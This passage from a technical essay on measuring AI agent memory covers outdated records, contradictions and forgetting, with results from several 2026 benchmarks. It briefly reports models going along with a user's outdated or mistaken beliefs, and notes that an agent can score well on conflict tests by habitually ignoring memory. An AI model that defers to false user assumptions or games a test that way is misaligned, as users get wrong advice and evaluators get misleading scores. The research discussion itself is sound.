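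On 46 of the returns, the agent received a note that named the puzzle type. It solved 52% of those, compared with 81% of the other 129. The specific notes may have lowered the success rate, or the agent may have written more specific notes about puzzles it found difficult, which would be the same distortion as in Simsek's hard tasks. Comparing memory on with memory off avoids this problem because both agents face the same puzzles.

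An agent with memory can also do worse than one without. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only added records scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory. Good's theorem rules out such a result for an ideal reasoner that correctly allows for facts changing, so the lower score reflects how the agent handled its old records.

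Outperforming an agent whose memory has been wiped is a weak test of an elaborate memory system. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval from the raw history, using three benchmarks and three models. The memory system did worse in 90 of the 99 comparisons. The paper split each result into a benefit (questions that only the memory system answered correctly) and a tax (questions that only plain retrieval answered correctly). A system that gains ten questions and loses ten has a net value of zero, but its developer can learn much more from it than from one that changes nothing. The experiments used over 20 billion tokens in more than 200 runs, or roughly 100 million per run.

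### What it takes to run these comparisons

To use replay, an evaluator must be able to return the environment to an earlier state. This is easy in a text game but often impossible elsewhere. For example, an evaluator can't reverse the sending of a parcel or erase a customer's memory of a conversation. A partial solution for Dana's assistant is to have it fill in the courier form twice, once with the record and once without, and send neither. Comparing the forms shows whether the record changed the action, but judging whether the change was an improvement still requires someone who knows where Dana lives.

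Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time without a record and 85% with it, an evaluator would need about 900 independent runs with the record and 900 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing runs that start from the same state can reduce that number, but each new record, situation and set of accompanying records needs its own comparison. Relevance labels take much less work because annotators can write them once and reuse them.

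A memory's measured effect also depends on the model and the prompt. Dana's old address will do less harm to a model that learns to check dates, so an estimate from last year's model may lead a developer to delete records that the new model could use safely. Lorica mentions an experiment in which more explicit directions for managing memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. A developer who changes either the model or the prompt therefore has to measure again.

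## Why does outdated memory need its own measure?

The records of Dana's old and new addresses match the question of where she lives about equally well. The question can't include the right street, because that is what the assistant is trying to find out, so any difference in similarity comes from incidental wording, not from which record is newer.

If chance decides the order, a fact with $v$ versions should have its current version ranked first about $1/v$ of the time. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, found that a vector search over real facts ranked the current version first for 46.4% of queries, close to the 48% expected by chance for facts with an average of 2.1 versions. The rate was 48.2% for facts with two versions and 28.9% for facts with three or more.

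### How StaleBench works

StaleBench uses 892 facts from Wikidata, a public database that often gives the years in which a fact was true. Each fact, such as an athlete's team or a company's owner, had one value at a time between 2010 and 2020 and changed at least once. A program turns every value into a sentence and gives the sentences to the memory system in date order. In Murshed's example, the system stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and then must find Sagan's current team. Wikidata's dates determine which value is current, so the labels don't depend on any model's judgment. Murshed tuned the systems on 424 facts and tested them on the other 468.

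The sentences contain no dates or words like "former", because a system could otherwise pass the test by reading those markers. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that removing such a marker from an earlier benchmark lowered baseline accuracy by up to 14 points.

Three of StaleBench's measures use only the top record. Current@1 is the share of queries where that record gives the current value of the right fact, stale@1 the share where it gives an outdated value, and miss@1 the share where it concerns a different fact. These three shares add up to 1. Contamination at 5 is the share of queries where the top five records include both a current and an outdated version of the fact.

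| Memory | Current@1 | Stale@1 | Miss@1 | Contamination at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.400 | 0.592 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| Vector search | 0.464 | 0.530 | 0.006 | 0.974 |
| Vector search, reranked by date | 0.925 | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.974 |
| Overwriting, same fact recognised by similarity | 0.859 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.137 |
| Overwriting, same fact recognised by exact name | 0.972 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.000 |

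The first three systems keep every statement. Vector search put an outdated version first for 53% of queries. Reranking takes the two most similar records and puts the newer one first. This doubles current@1 but doesn't change contamination, because the list still contains the same five records. Because it compares only two records, reranking does much worse on facts with three or more versions, where current@1 was 0.533. The last two systems check whether a new statement describes a fact they already store and, if so, replace the old version.

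A low contamination score can be misleading on its own. A list with only the outdated version scores 0, the same as a list with only the current one, so a system could get a perfect score by deleting every current record. Murshed therefore always reports the contamination score together with current@k.

### Better ranking, worse answers

Murshed then gave each system's top five records to two readers, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, without showing any dates. Reranking had raised current@1 from 0.464 to 0.925, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 0.558 to 0.329. GLM's accuracy rose only from 0.611 to 0.677.

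To find out why, Murshed built some contexts by hand:

| What the reader sees | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.088 | 0.244 |
| The current statement | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| An outdated statement, then the current one | 0.850 | 0.637 |
| The current statement, then an outdated one | 0.314 | 0.592 |
| An outdated statement | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A single outdated statement makes both readers' answers much worse. For Qwen, the effect also depends heavily on order, because it tends to answer with whichever statement comes last. Reranking moves the current statement to the top of the list, farthest from the question, and leaves the outdated one closer to the question.

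Part of the problem is therefore the layout of the prompt. When Murshed reversed the order of the five records, Qwen's accuracy with reranking rose from 0.329 to 0.703. With plain vector search, the same change altered 213 of 468 answers, but about as many got worse as got better, so accuracy rose by less than a point. This fits Cuconasu and colleagues' earlier finding that the order of real search results hardly affects average accuracy. Reranking, however, puts the two versions in the same order nearly every time, so the effects no longer cancel.

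*When Context Changes* (2026) found that moving an explicitly obsolete value closer to the question raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of outdated answers from 21.7% to 27.8%. The move had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o, so sensitivity to position varies between models.

### Two systems with the same top record

Reranking and overwriting differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in accuracy between them. Murshed therefore built two systems that differ in only one way.

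Both systems identify the fact a question is about by matching the name in it against a list of known subjects. They then put their stored statements of that fact at the top of the results, newest first. They differ only at the write stage, where one system keeps every version and the other replaces the old version when a new one arrives. Both return the same record at rank 1 for all 468 queries, so any differences between their results are in ranks 2 to 5.

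| | Keeps every version | Overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| Current@1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Contamination at 5 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Statements stored | 995 | 464 |
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.327 | 0.983 |
| Accuracy, GLM-4.6 | 0.684 | 0.979 |

Accuracy differs by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM, but current@1 does not show either gap. Current@5 is even higher for the worse system, which always has the current version because it never deletes anything.

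Position probably explains much of Qwen's loss, since the current statement always comes first, which is Qwen's worst case. It is less likely to explain GLM's, because order made a difference of only 4.5 points for GLM in the hand-built contexts, and that could be chance.

StaleBench doesn't report precision or nDCG, but both can easily be calculated for this pair. Of the 468 test facts, 423 have one current and one outdated statement. For such a fact, the system that keeps both statements returns the current one at rank 1, the outdated one at rank 2, and three statements about other facts. The system that overwrites returns the current statement and four statements about other facts.

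If only current statements count as relevant, each list has one relevant record, at rank 1. The two systems therefore tie, with a precision at 5 of 1/5 and an nDCG at 5 of 1.

If both versions count as relevant, the system that keeps everything has relevant records at ranks 1 and 2. Its precision is 2/5 and its nDCG is 1. The other system has a precision of 1/5 and an nDCG of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/\log_2 3} = \frac{1}{1.631} = 0.61$$

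| Which statements count as relevant | Measure | Keeps every version | Overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | Precision at 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Current only | nDCG at 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both versions | Precision at 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both versions | nDCG at 5 | 1.0 | 0.61 |

So the measures either tie or favour the system whose reader gets two thirds of the answers wrong. Grades don't help. With a grade of 3 for the current statement and 1 for the outdated one, the overwriting system's nDCG is 3/3.631 = 0.83, still below 1. Any positive credit for the outdated statement rewards the system that returns it, and zero credit produces a tie. (The tie also requires that the store holds just one current statement. If a player returns to an old team, two statements give the current value, and precision again favours the system that keeps both.)

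A measure can rank the two systems correctly only if the outdated statement lowers a list's score. UDCG, which penalizes distractors, does this if the annotator labels the outdated statement irrelevant. With a utility of 1 for the current statement, −1 for the outdated one and 0 for the rest, the overwriting system scores $\sigma(0.2)$, or 0.55, and the other scores $\sigma(0.133)$, or 0.53. The order is right, but the scores differ by only about 0.02, while the systems differ by 66 points in accuracy.

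The evidence for contamination is less certain outside this pair. Murshed compared seven systems two at a time with each reader, which gives 42 comparisons. Current@1 favoured the system with which the reader was less accurate in 13 of them, and contamination at 5 did so in two, with eight ties. Among the 24 comparisons between systems someone might realistically use, the counts were three and zero, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Contamination also can't explain why reranking hurt Qwen, since contamination is 0.974 with and without reranking. Murshed suggests that a better measure might account for where the last outdated version appears in the list.

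### Showing the dates

A much simpler remedy is to show the reader the year of each statement. These are the accuracies when Murshed did so:

| Memory | Qwen, no dates | Qwen, dates | GLM, no dates | GLM, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0.558 | 0.959 | 0.611 | 0.957 |
| Vector search, reranked by date | 0.329 | 0.957 | 0.677 | 0.944 |
| Keeps every version (from the pair) | 0.327 | 0.983 | 0.684 | 0.957 |
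| Overwrites (from the pair) | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.972 |

The gap between the pair disappears for Qwen and shrinks to 1.5 points for GLM. Even plain vector search does well, even though it ranks an outdated record first more than half the time. These results are a strong objection to treating contamination as a measure of harm. Contamination means that a list contains a conflict the reader will have to settle, and a reader with reliable dates usually can. For Dana's assistant, adding a date to each address might be enough.

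Ranking memories by date works only if the dates are right. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, current@1 fell from 0.925 to 0.484 for date reranking and from 0.989 to 0.491 for the system that keeps every version and sorts by date. A reader that relied on the same dates would presumably make errors too. Imported records and badly set clocks can cause milder forms of the same problem.

Overwriting doesn't use timestamps, but it relies on records arriving in the order in which they became true. Shuffling the order of arrival lowered current@1 for overwriting by exact name from 0.972 to 0.472. In a more realistic test, the old version of a quarter of the facts arrived after the new one, and current@1 fell to 0.729. Contamination stayed at 0.000 throughout because the late record had replaced the current one, leaving nothing to conflict with it, so only stale@1 and current@1 show this kind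 of failure.

Some memory systems don't return the dates a reader would need. Mem0, one of the systems Murshed tested, returns the times it created and updated a memory, but not when the fact became true.

Keeping every version also takes more space, 995 statements against 464 in the pair. If the store has a size limit, outdated versions push out records the agent still needs. In a simulation with 12 changing facts, shrinking the store from 40 records to 12 lowered date reranking's current@1 from 0.82 to 0.47, while overwriting stayed at 1.00.

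### When the model already knows the old answer

Models don't always follow the order of events even when the prompt explains it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used a test in which every statement has a number and the prompt tells the model that higher numbers are newer and replace lower ones. For each of 74 questions, they built two contexts of four statements. One had the latest statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version of the latest statement.

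| Context | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Latest statement and three unrelated | 100% | 100% |
| Latest statement, outdated version and two unrelated | 44.6% | 87.8% |

All 50 answers that went from right to wrong gave the outdated value. Because both contexts had the same length, prompt and latest statement, this is evidence that an outdated record does more harm than an unrelated one of the same kind.

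When Poikarayil and colleagues let a keyword search fill 512 tokens of context instead of 64, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%. Recall was perfect at both sizes, since the search results included the latest statement for every question.

Numbers helped little here, while dates helped a lot in StaleBench. The likely reason is that the updates in this test are invented, so the model's own knowledge favours the outdated value. For example, one statement says that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and a later one says that Thomas Kyd did. A model learns nothing about Dana's old address in training, so this bias should be weaker for facts like that. But the same bias could arise whenever a public fact, such as who runs a company, changes after training. The difference between the two Qwen models also suggests that stronger models are less affected.

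### Recognising two versions of one fact

A system can overwrite an old version only if it recognises that the new statement is about the same fact. In the tests so far, every statement contained the subject's full name, which makes that easy. Real conversations use short forms. Murshed therefore replaced the name in later statements with a shorter one, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard:

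| How the system recognises the same fact | Current@1 with full names | Current@1 with short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Similarity of the whole statement | 0.859 | 0.513 |
| GLM-4.6 decides | 0.846 | 0.459 |
| Approximate name match | 0.968 | 0.714 |
| Approximate name match, also used on the question | 0.989 | 0.831 |

The best of these methods is an old one that compares three-letter sequences. It has an advantage over GLM-4.6 because it starts with a list of the subjects' full names, but it would work poorly on nicknames that share no letters with the name. Still, a memory that overwrites almost perfectly on tidy test data may fail on ordinary conversation, so a staleness test should vary how people refer to things.

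### Four memory systems

Murshed also ran three widely available memory systems and a reconstruction of a fourth, ERASE, on 150 of the facts. Qwen2.5 14B answered the questions, without dates. Where the table names a model, that model managed the memory. The Current@1 and contamination scores are for full names.

| System | Current@1 | Contamination at 5 | Accuracy, full names | Accuracy, short names |
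|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, release 0.1.118 | 0.573 | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.500 |
| Mem0, release 2.0.11 | 0.480 | 0.947 | 0.627 | 0.580 |
| Graphiti, default search | 0.347 | 0.947 | 0.593 | 0.433 |
| Graphiti, valid records first | 0.833 | 0.120 | 0.893 | 0.773 |
| LangMem with Qwen | 0.773 | 0.173 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| LangMem with GLM | 0.147 | 0.753 | 0.613 | 0.413 |
| ERASE with Qwen | 0.860 | 0.100 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
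| ERASE with GLM | 0.953 | 0.060 | 0.980 | 0.813 |

Mem0 is supposed to compare each new statement with its stored memories and update them. The older release does this, but the newer one only adds memories by default, and it stored 857 memories from 329 statements.

Graphiti marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, and it did so 157 times for 179 changes. But its default search returns the invalid records along with the valid ones. Moving the valid records to the top raised accuracy from 0.593 to 0.893.

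LangMem revises stored memories. When it used GLM to do this, it merged them into career histories that named several teams and years, some of which must have come from GLM's training. The histories were often factually accurate but did not make the current value clear to the reader.

ERASE looks up the five stored records nearest to each new one and uses a model to decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. With GLM it did best of all, but with Qwen it sometimes deleted facts that hadn't changed, and for 13% of the facts no version was left in the top five.

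With 150 questions, an accuracy of 0.72 is uncertain by about seven points either way, so small differences mean little. The scoring method changed the older Mem0's result by more than that. Murshed first traced each returned memory to the statement it came from, which gave a current@1 of 0.913. Scoring by the memories' text gave the 0.573 in the table. The scores differ because Mem0's updates had often attached the new statement's label to a memory without changing the old text. A staleness score for a system that rewrites its records should use the text as well.

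### When memory is worse than no memory

The earlier examples all involve questions that a reader can rarely answer without memory. When an agent can do reasonably well on its own, an outdated record may leave it worse off than having none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition for this:

$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability that the search returns an outdated record, $\eta$ is the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ is what the agent gains from records that are still correct. Overwriting old records lowers $\xi$, and showing the agent each record's date lowers $\eta$.

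They tested three kinds of task in which the right choice changed partway through, such as which software tool would accept a file. Append-only memory keeps every record in use. TEPA, their own system, withdraws a record from searches after repeated evidence against it, but keeps it in an archive. These are the success rates after the change:

| Task | No memory | Append-only memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
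| Simulated tools | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Tools run on real files | 0.298 | 0.203 | 0.950 |
| User preferences | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.872 |

The first row matches the figures of 0.21 and 0.31 that Bronsdon cited. Append-only memory did worse than no memory in all three tests, but a fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model, to keep a model's randomness out of the results. The tests therefore show what happens to an agent that relies on its records mechanically, but not how often a language model would follow an outdated record. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in a separate test of updated facts. Append-only memory scored 0.583 and TEPA 0.890, but the test didn't include an agent without memory for comparison.

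A simple overwriting memory did no better than append-only on the two tool tasks. It replaced a record only after the agent succeeded with something new, but the agent kept choosing the wrong tool because of the old record. On preferences, handling change well only stopped memory from doing harm. TEPA did slightly better than no memory after the change, and the two were statistically indistinguishable over the whole run.

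Evidence from language models suggests that outdated text can be worse than none. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and counted how often a model that answered correctly on its own became wrong after reading one outdated document. GPT-5.5 became wrong on 74 of 83 medical questions. Such rates depend heavily on prompt wording. When the prompt told models to follow the document over their own knowledge, a Qwen model went wrong in 75% of cases and a Llama model in 66%, compared with 37% and 30% without that instruction.

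Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help when models see only the outdated document. They kept the document the same and dated the question either before or after the guidance changed, which made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

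This limits how much dates can help an agent's memory. In StaleBench, the reader sees two dated versions and can pick the newer one. But a date on a single record shows only when someone wrote it, not whether it is still true. If a search returns only Dana's old address, dated last year, the assistant can't tell that she has moved. It could if the record had an end date, but a person or program has to add one when she moves.

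### Facts that go out of date by implication

A new record can make an old one outdated even when the two are about different things. A user may say they cycle to work every day and later mention having broken a leg. The second message isn't about commuting, but it makes the first a bad basis for planning next week's travel. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases in which a later message implicitly makes an earlier one outdated. In half of them, the two messages concern the same thing, such as a home in Seattle and then a new lease in Portland. In the other half, the change follows indirectly, as with the broken leg.

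Each case has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second takes it for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models that received the whole history, with 55.2% overall:

| Kind of change | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
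|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Indirect consequence | 69% | 14% | 55% |

A model that knows a fact is outdated will often go along with a user who assumes it is still true. Newer models may do better, but a staleness test with only direct questions would have missed most of this problem in this model.

Chao and colleagues then examined LightMem, a memory system with GPT-4o-mini as its reader. For direct questions, the newer message was among the top 20 results 77.5% of the time, but an old record ranked first in 88.2% of cases. Even when the search found the newer message, the answer was wrong for 56% of direct questions, 79% of ordinary requests and 99% of questions that assumed the old fact.

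The paper's own prototype, CUPMem, checks each new message for stored facts that it might affect and marks those as outdated before anyone asks. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the same model given only the conversation history. It was much weaker on ordinary requests, scoring 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change.

Contamination at k is hard to apply to such cases. To count the bicycle record as outdated, an annotator has to notice that a broken leg rules out cycling and decide for how long, since the record may be correct again once the leg heals.

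## Why does contradiction need its own measure?

Outdated records often cause contradictions, but each problem can occur without the other. If Dana's old address is the only one in the store, it is outdated, but no other record contradicts it. Two undated notes might also conflict, one allowing drivers to leave Dana's parcels with her neighbour and the other forbidding it. Neither note has to be outdated, since one may have been wrong from the start, or the ban may cover only expensive parcels.

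Contamination at k can flag a pair of records only if the evaluator knows which one is current. A measure of contradiction has to work without that knowledge.

### A relation between two records

*MemGuard* is a system that manages the lessons an agent stores from past tasks. Its developers, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, define conflict as a function of two records:

$$\text{conflict}(m_i, m_j) = \mathbf{1}[\text{sim}_{ij} > 0.72]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{act}_i \neq \text{act}_j \ \text{ or }\ \ell_i \neq \ell_j]$$

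Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity $\text{sim}_{ij}$ measures how closely two records match in task type and conditions, $\text{act}$ is the action a record recommends, and $\ell$ is a model's label for whether the original attempt succeeded. Two records therefore conflict if they cover similar situations but recommend different actions or have different success labels.

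Precision and nDCG can't express this, because they give each record a value and add the values up. Suppose the store holds four notes on where to leave Dana's parcels. Dana wrote two, one saying "porch" ($D_p$) and one saying "neighbour" ($D_n$), and a driver wrote two with the same instructions ($C_p$ and $C_n$). A search returns one of Dana's notes at rank 1 and one of the driver's at rank 2. With any values $v$ and any rank weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

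$$\underbrace{[w_1v(D_p)+w_2v(C_p)]+[w_1v(D_n)+w_2v(C_n)]}_{\text{the two lists that agree}} = \underbrace{[w_1v(D_p)+w_2v(C_n)]+[w_1v(D_n)+w_2v(C_p)]}_{\text{the two lists that conflict}}$$

However individual records are labelled, the two consistent lists have the same average score as the two conflicting lists, so no labelling can score both consistent lists above both conflicting ones.

A record can also conflict with something outside the store, such as a new address on today's order form. The retrieved list then contains only one side of the conflict.

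The evaluator therefore has to look at what the agent does, and it helps to score three things separately. Detection is whether the agent notices that the notes disagree. Resolution is whether it picks one for a good reason, such as a later date or a more reliable source. Disclosure is whether it asks Dana, or at least mentions the conflict, when there is no good reason to pick either note. An agent that overlooks the conflict can still deliver to the right place by luck.

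### Right answers without detection

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested six memory systems on conversations with 12 simulated users, each covering four years. In one kind of test, a fixed fact such as the user's birthplace comes up in one session, and a false version comes up in a later one. The system has to give the true value. A separate score shows whether it recognised that the history contained incompatible claims. All figures are percentages:

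| System | True record in the top 3 | Correct answer | Conflict recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 56.9 | 43.8 | 23.6 |
| Memobase | 52.8 | 41.7 | 6.9 |
| Letta | 41.7 | 22.2 | 20.3 |
| A-Mem | 36.1 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| LangMem | 31.9 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| Mem0 | 29.2 | 19.4 | 15.3 |

Retrieval predicts the answers well here, with a correlation of 0.95 between the first two columns. But the correlation between retrieval and recognising the conflict is −0.18, which for six systems is no evidence of a relationship either way. Memobase has the second-best accuracy and by far the worst recognition. It keeps a structured profile of each user, so it may have stored only one of the two claims.

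Searching for opposing words is a poor way to detect conflicts. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on TANGLE, their benchmark of 541 conflicts in personal memory, and it found only 18% of them.

### Conflicts that the write stage creates or loses

A memory system can lose one side of a conflict before any search takes place. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, checked for such errors by comparing what systems stored after each session with a list of what they should have added or changed. These are the results for updates in the shorter of their two sets of conversations, in percent. The last column follows from the others:

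| System | Correct updates | Wrong updates | Missed updates | Wrong, as a share of updates made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 0.7 |
| Zep | 47.3 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 0.9 |
| Mem0 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 1.7 |
| Supermemory | 16.4 | 1.2 | 82.5 | 6.6 |
| Memobase | 5.2 | 0.6 | 94.3 | 9.6 |

The low rates of wrong updates are partly due to how few updates the systems made at all. Memobase has almost the same rate as Mem0, but it got nearly one in ten of its own updates wrong. (Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system with the best results.)

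A system that misses an update can have a memory store that is consistent but wrong. A system can also create a contradiction by storing something the user never said. In one of HaluMem's examples, the assistant mentions the user's friends Linda and Mark, and the user's reply refers to Linda and Joseph. If the system stores both versions, the assistant's mistake creates a conflict in memory. MemOS ignored only 45% of such unconfirmed statements. Memobase ignored 81%, but it also stored only 15% of the facts it should have.

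Chen and colleagues list version conflicts among the errors that updating can cause, but they score updates only as correct, wrong or missed, so their scores don't show how often both versions remain in the store.

TANGLE comes closer to measuring this. It ran conversations through four memory systems and checked whether everything needed to see the conflict reached the reader. Everything did in 91.7% of cases with Letta, 69.1% with Mem0, 47.0% with A-Mem and 46.2% with MemOS. MemOS scored lowest here but gave the most correct answers in *MemConflict*, so a system that is good at returning one right value may be bad at preserving a disagreement.

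### When both sides reach the reader

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested what agents do when a user's past beliefs or preferences point to the wrong answer. Three of their five tasks involve a conflict:

- In the task on objective facts, the memory contains a familiar mistake. For example, the user likes a saying about insanity and attributes it to Einstein, but there is no consensus on who said it first.
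- In the task that sets memory against evidence, the user prefers a summarising tool called Atlas because it is familiar. The new job is to summarise financial reports, and tests show that another tool, Boreal, preserves figures better.
- In the task on choosing the valid memory, the user has replaced an old preference with a new one.

Memory made answers to the factual questions worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% correctly without memory and between 56% and 63% with the seven memory systems.

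With the small model Qwen3-8B as the reader, 61% to 62% of errors across Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the needed memory. This figure seems to combine the three systems, because A-Mem's results on the separate tasks imply at least 70% for A-Mem alone. The cause of failure also depends on the task. When memory conflicted with evidence, nearly all of A-Mem's errors came after retrieval, while LightMem failed to retrieve what was needed in 96% of cases.

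Here are the results of that task for both readers, in percent. The first column is from the runs with DeepSeek, and the Qwen runs were within five points of it:

| Memory | Evidence and preference both retrieved | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | 100 | 17.0 | 84.3 |
| A-Mem | 100 | 25.9 | 82.6 |
| MemGPT | 83 | 3.7 | 34.7 |
| MemoryBank | 46 | 13.7 | 52.7 |
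| Mem0 | 45 | 21.3 | 41.7 |
| SuperMemory | 3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| LightMem | 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

A-Mem retrieved both sides of the contradiction almost every time, yet its accuracy was 26% with one reader and 83% with the other. Still, with DeepSeek as the reader, accuracy had a 0.90 correlation with the share of evidence retrieved, and the systems that almost never found the evidence almost never answered correctly. Retrieval scores therefore become more useful as the reader gets better at weighing the evidence it receives.

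Telling the model to be careful only partly solves the problem. When Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek not to let preferences override evidence, its accuracy on this task rose from 59.7% to 91.3% with the full conversation in view. But on requests where it should have followed the user's taste, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 43.3%. An agent can therefore score well on conflicts by habitually ignoring memory. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average accuracy over the five tasks from 67.7% to 40.8%.

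### Good reasons for choosing a record

When records conflict, the majority can be wrong because several records may share the same bias. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulates people whose habits appear in five sources, including a planner that overstates what they will do and a device log with gaps. The paper's best method learns from labelled examples how each source tends to distort the truth, then combines the reports using Bayes' rule.

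| How the system settles the conflict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned reliability of each source | 80.3% |
| Best single source for each question | 77.3% |
| Best language model, given only a prompt | 70.0% |
| Majority vote | about 69% |

Majority voting does worse than trusting one well-chosen source because biased sources can outvote an accurate one. Describing each source's bias in the prompt helped the language models by only 0.8 to 5.9 points. However, the learned method trained on correct answers from the same simulation, and a shop with a few notes about Dana would not have such answers.

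A record's authority is another good reason to prefer it. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) points out that in shared memories, a single team decision can invalidate many individual logs, even if those logs closely match a later query.

To check why an agent chose one record over another, an evaluator can swap the records' dates or sources and leave the claims unchanged. If the agent relies on dates, swapping them should change its choice. If it still chooses the same claim, it is probably relying on something else, such as position or familiarity.

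### When nothing settles the conflict

TANGLE contains only conflicts that the records can't settle. In one case, the user asks what documents to gather for an insurance claim on damaged equipment. A written policy requires people to file individually, but someone has mentioned a verbal exception that nobody has verified. A good answer might be to gather documents that would work either way and get the exception confirmed in writing.

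Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for missing information, and staying faithful to the records. Even when given all the records, none of the five models tested reached an average of 15 out of 20. All five, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored lowest on asking for missing information.

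The gap was widest for habits that keep reversing, such as a sleep schedule that the user adopts, drops and tries again. Answers averaged about 3.5 for faithfulness but only 0.7 to 1.0 for confidence and under 0.7 for asking. The models recounted the reversals accurately, then gave advice as if the latest habit would last.

No conflict in TANGLE has a settled answer, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent also asks when it shouldn't. An assistant that asked about every delivery would annoy Dana, even if it scored well for asking. A fair test would also include conflicts that a date or source settles, and measure how often the agent asks in each group. MERIT has the opposite weakness, since it counted Claude Opus 4.8's request for a supervisor's confirmation as a failure.

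### Updates, exceptions and mistakes

All of these scores need labels, and labelling a conflict can be hard. Suppose one record says that Dana wants afternoon deliveries and a later one says mornings. The same two records fit at least three explanations:

| What happened | When the next parcel should come |
|---|---|
| Dana changed her mind | Morning |
| Dana wanted one parcel in the morning because she was going out later | Afternoon |
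| The assistant wrote down the wrong time | Afternoon |

Tao and colleagues decide in advance which facts about a simulated user can change. When the user gives a new home or job, the later value is correct. Birthplace and education are fixed, so a later value that conflicts with the first is false. Some preferences depend on conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, and both remain true. LangMem did best of the six systems on real changes, with 49.7% correct, but got only 19.4% on false contradictions and 15.6% on conditional preferences. That pattern would fit a system that usually treats the latest statement as correct, and an average over all three categories would hide it.

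Fixing the answers in advance can also penalize sensible responses. A real user who gives a second birthplace may be correcting an earlier slip. If the conversation doesn't indicate which is right, the agent should ask, but a benchmark that accepts only the first birthplace would mark that as wrong. None of the seven earlier conflict benchmarks that Yang and colleagues compared with TANGLE accepted more than one valid response.

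Annotators could instead have a third option, "the records don't settle this", alongside labels for which record is right. Cases with that label would count toward the disclosure score but not the accuracy score. Annotators would still disagree on some cases. When two people rated the same TANGLE answers, their scores were within one point of each other 85.8% of the time, and counting that as agreement is lenient on a scale from 0 to 4.

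## How should forgetting be scored?

In a test collection, every system searches the same documents, and none can delete any of them. An agent decides what to save and what to delete, so two agents that receive the same conversations can end up searching different memories. A score for forgetting has to cover those decisions as well as the search.

### Two errors

An agent can keep a record that should go, such as Dana's old address, or lose one that should stay, such as her preference for afternoons. Suppose two versions of the shop's assistant each start with 100 records, of which 20 should go:

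| Assistant | Kept, but should go (of 20) | Lost, but should stay (of 80) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Deletes too much | 0 | 20 | 80% |

Both assistants have the same average, but the first may send parcels to old addresses, while the second has lost a quarter of the information it needs. The first should forget more and the second less, so an evaluator should report the two error rates separately.

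Recall can hide losses completely, because its denominator counts only the relevant records still in the store. Suppose Dana has made ten requests about her parcels and the assistant has deleted six. A search that returns the other four has a recall of 4/4 = 1. The score rewards the system for having destroyed the evidence. A fair score counts everything the agent was told:

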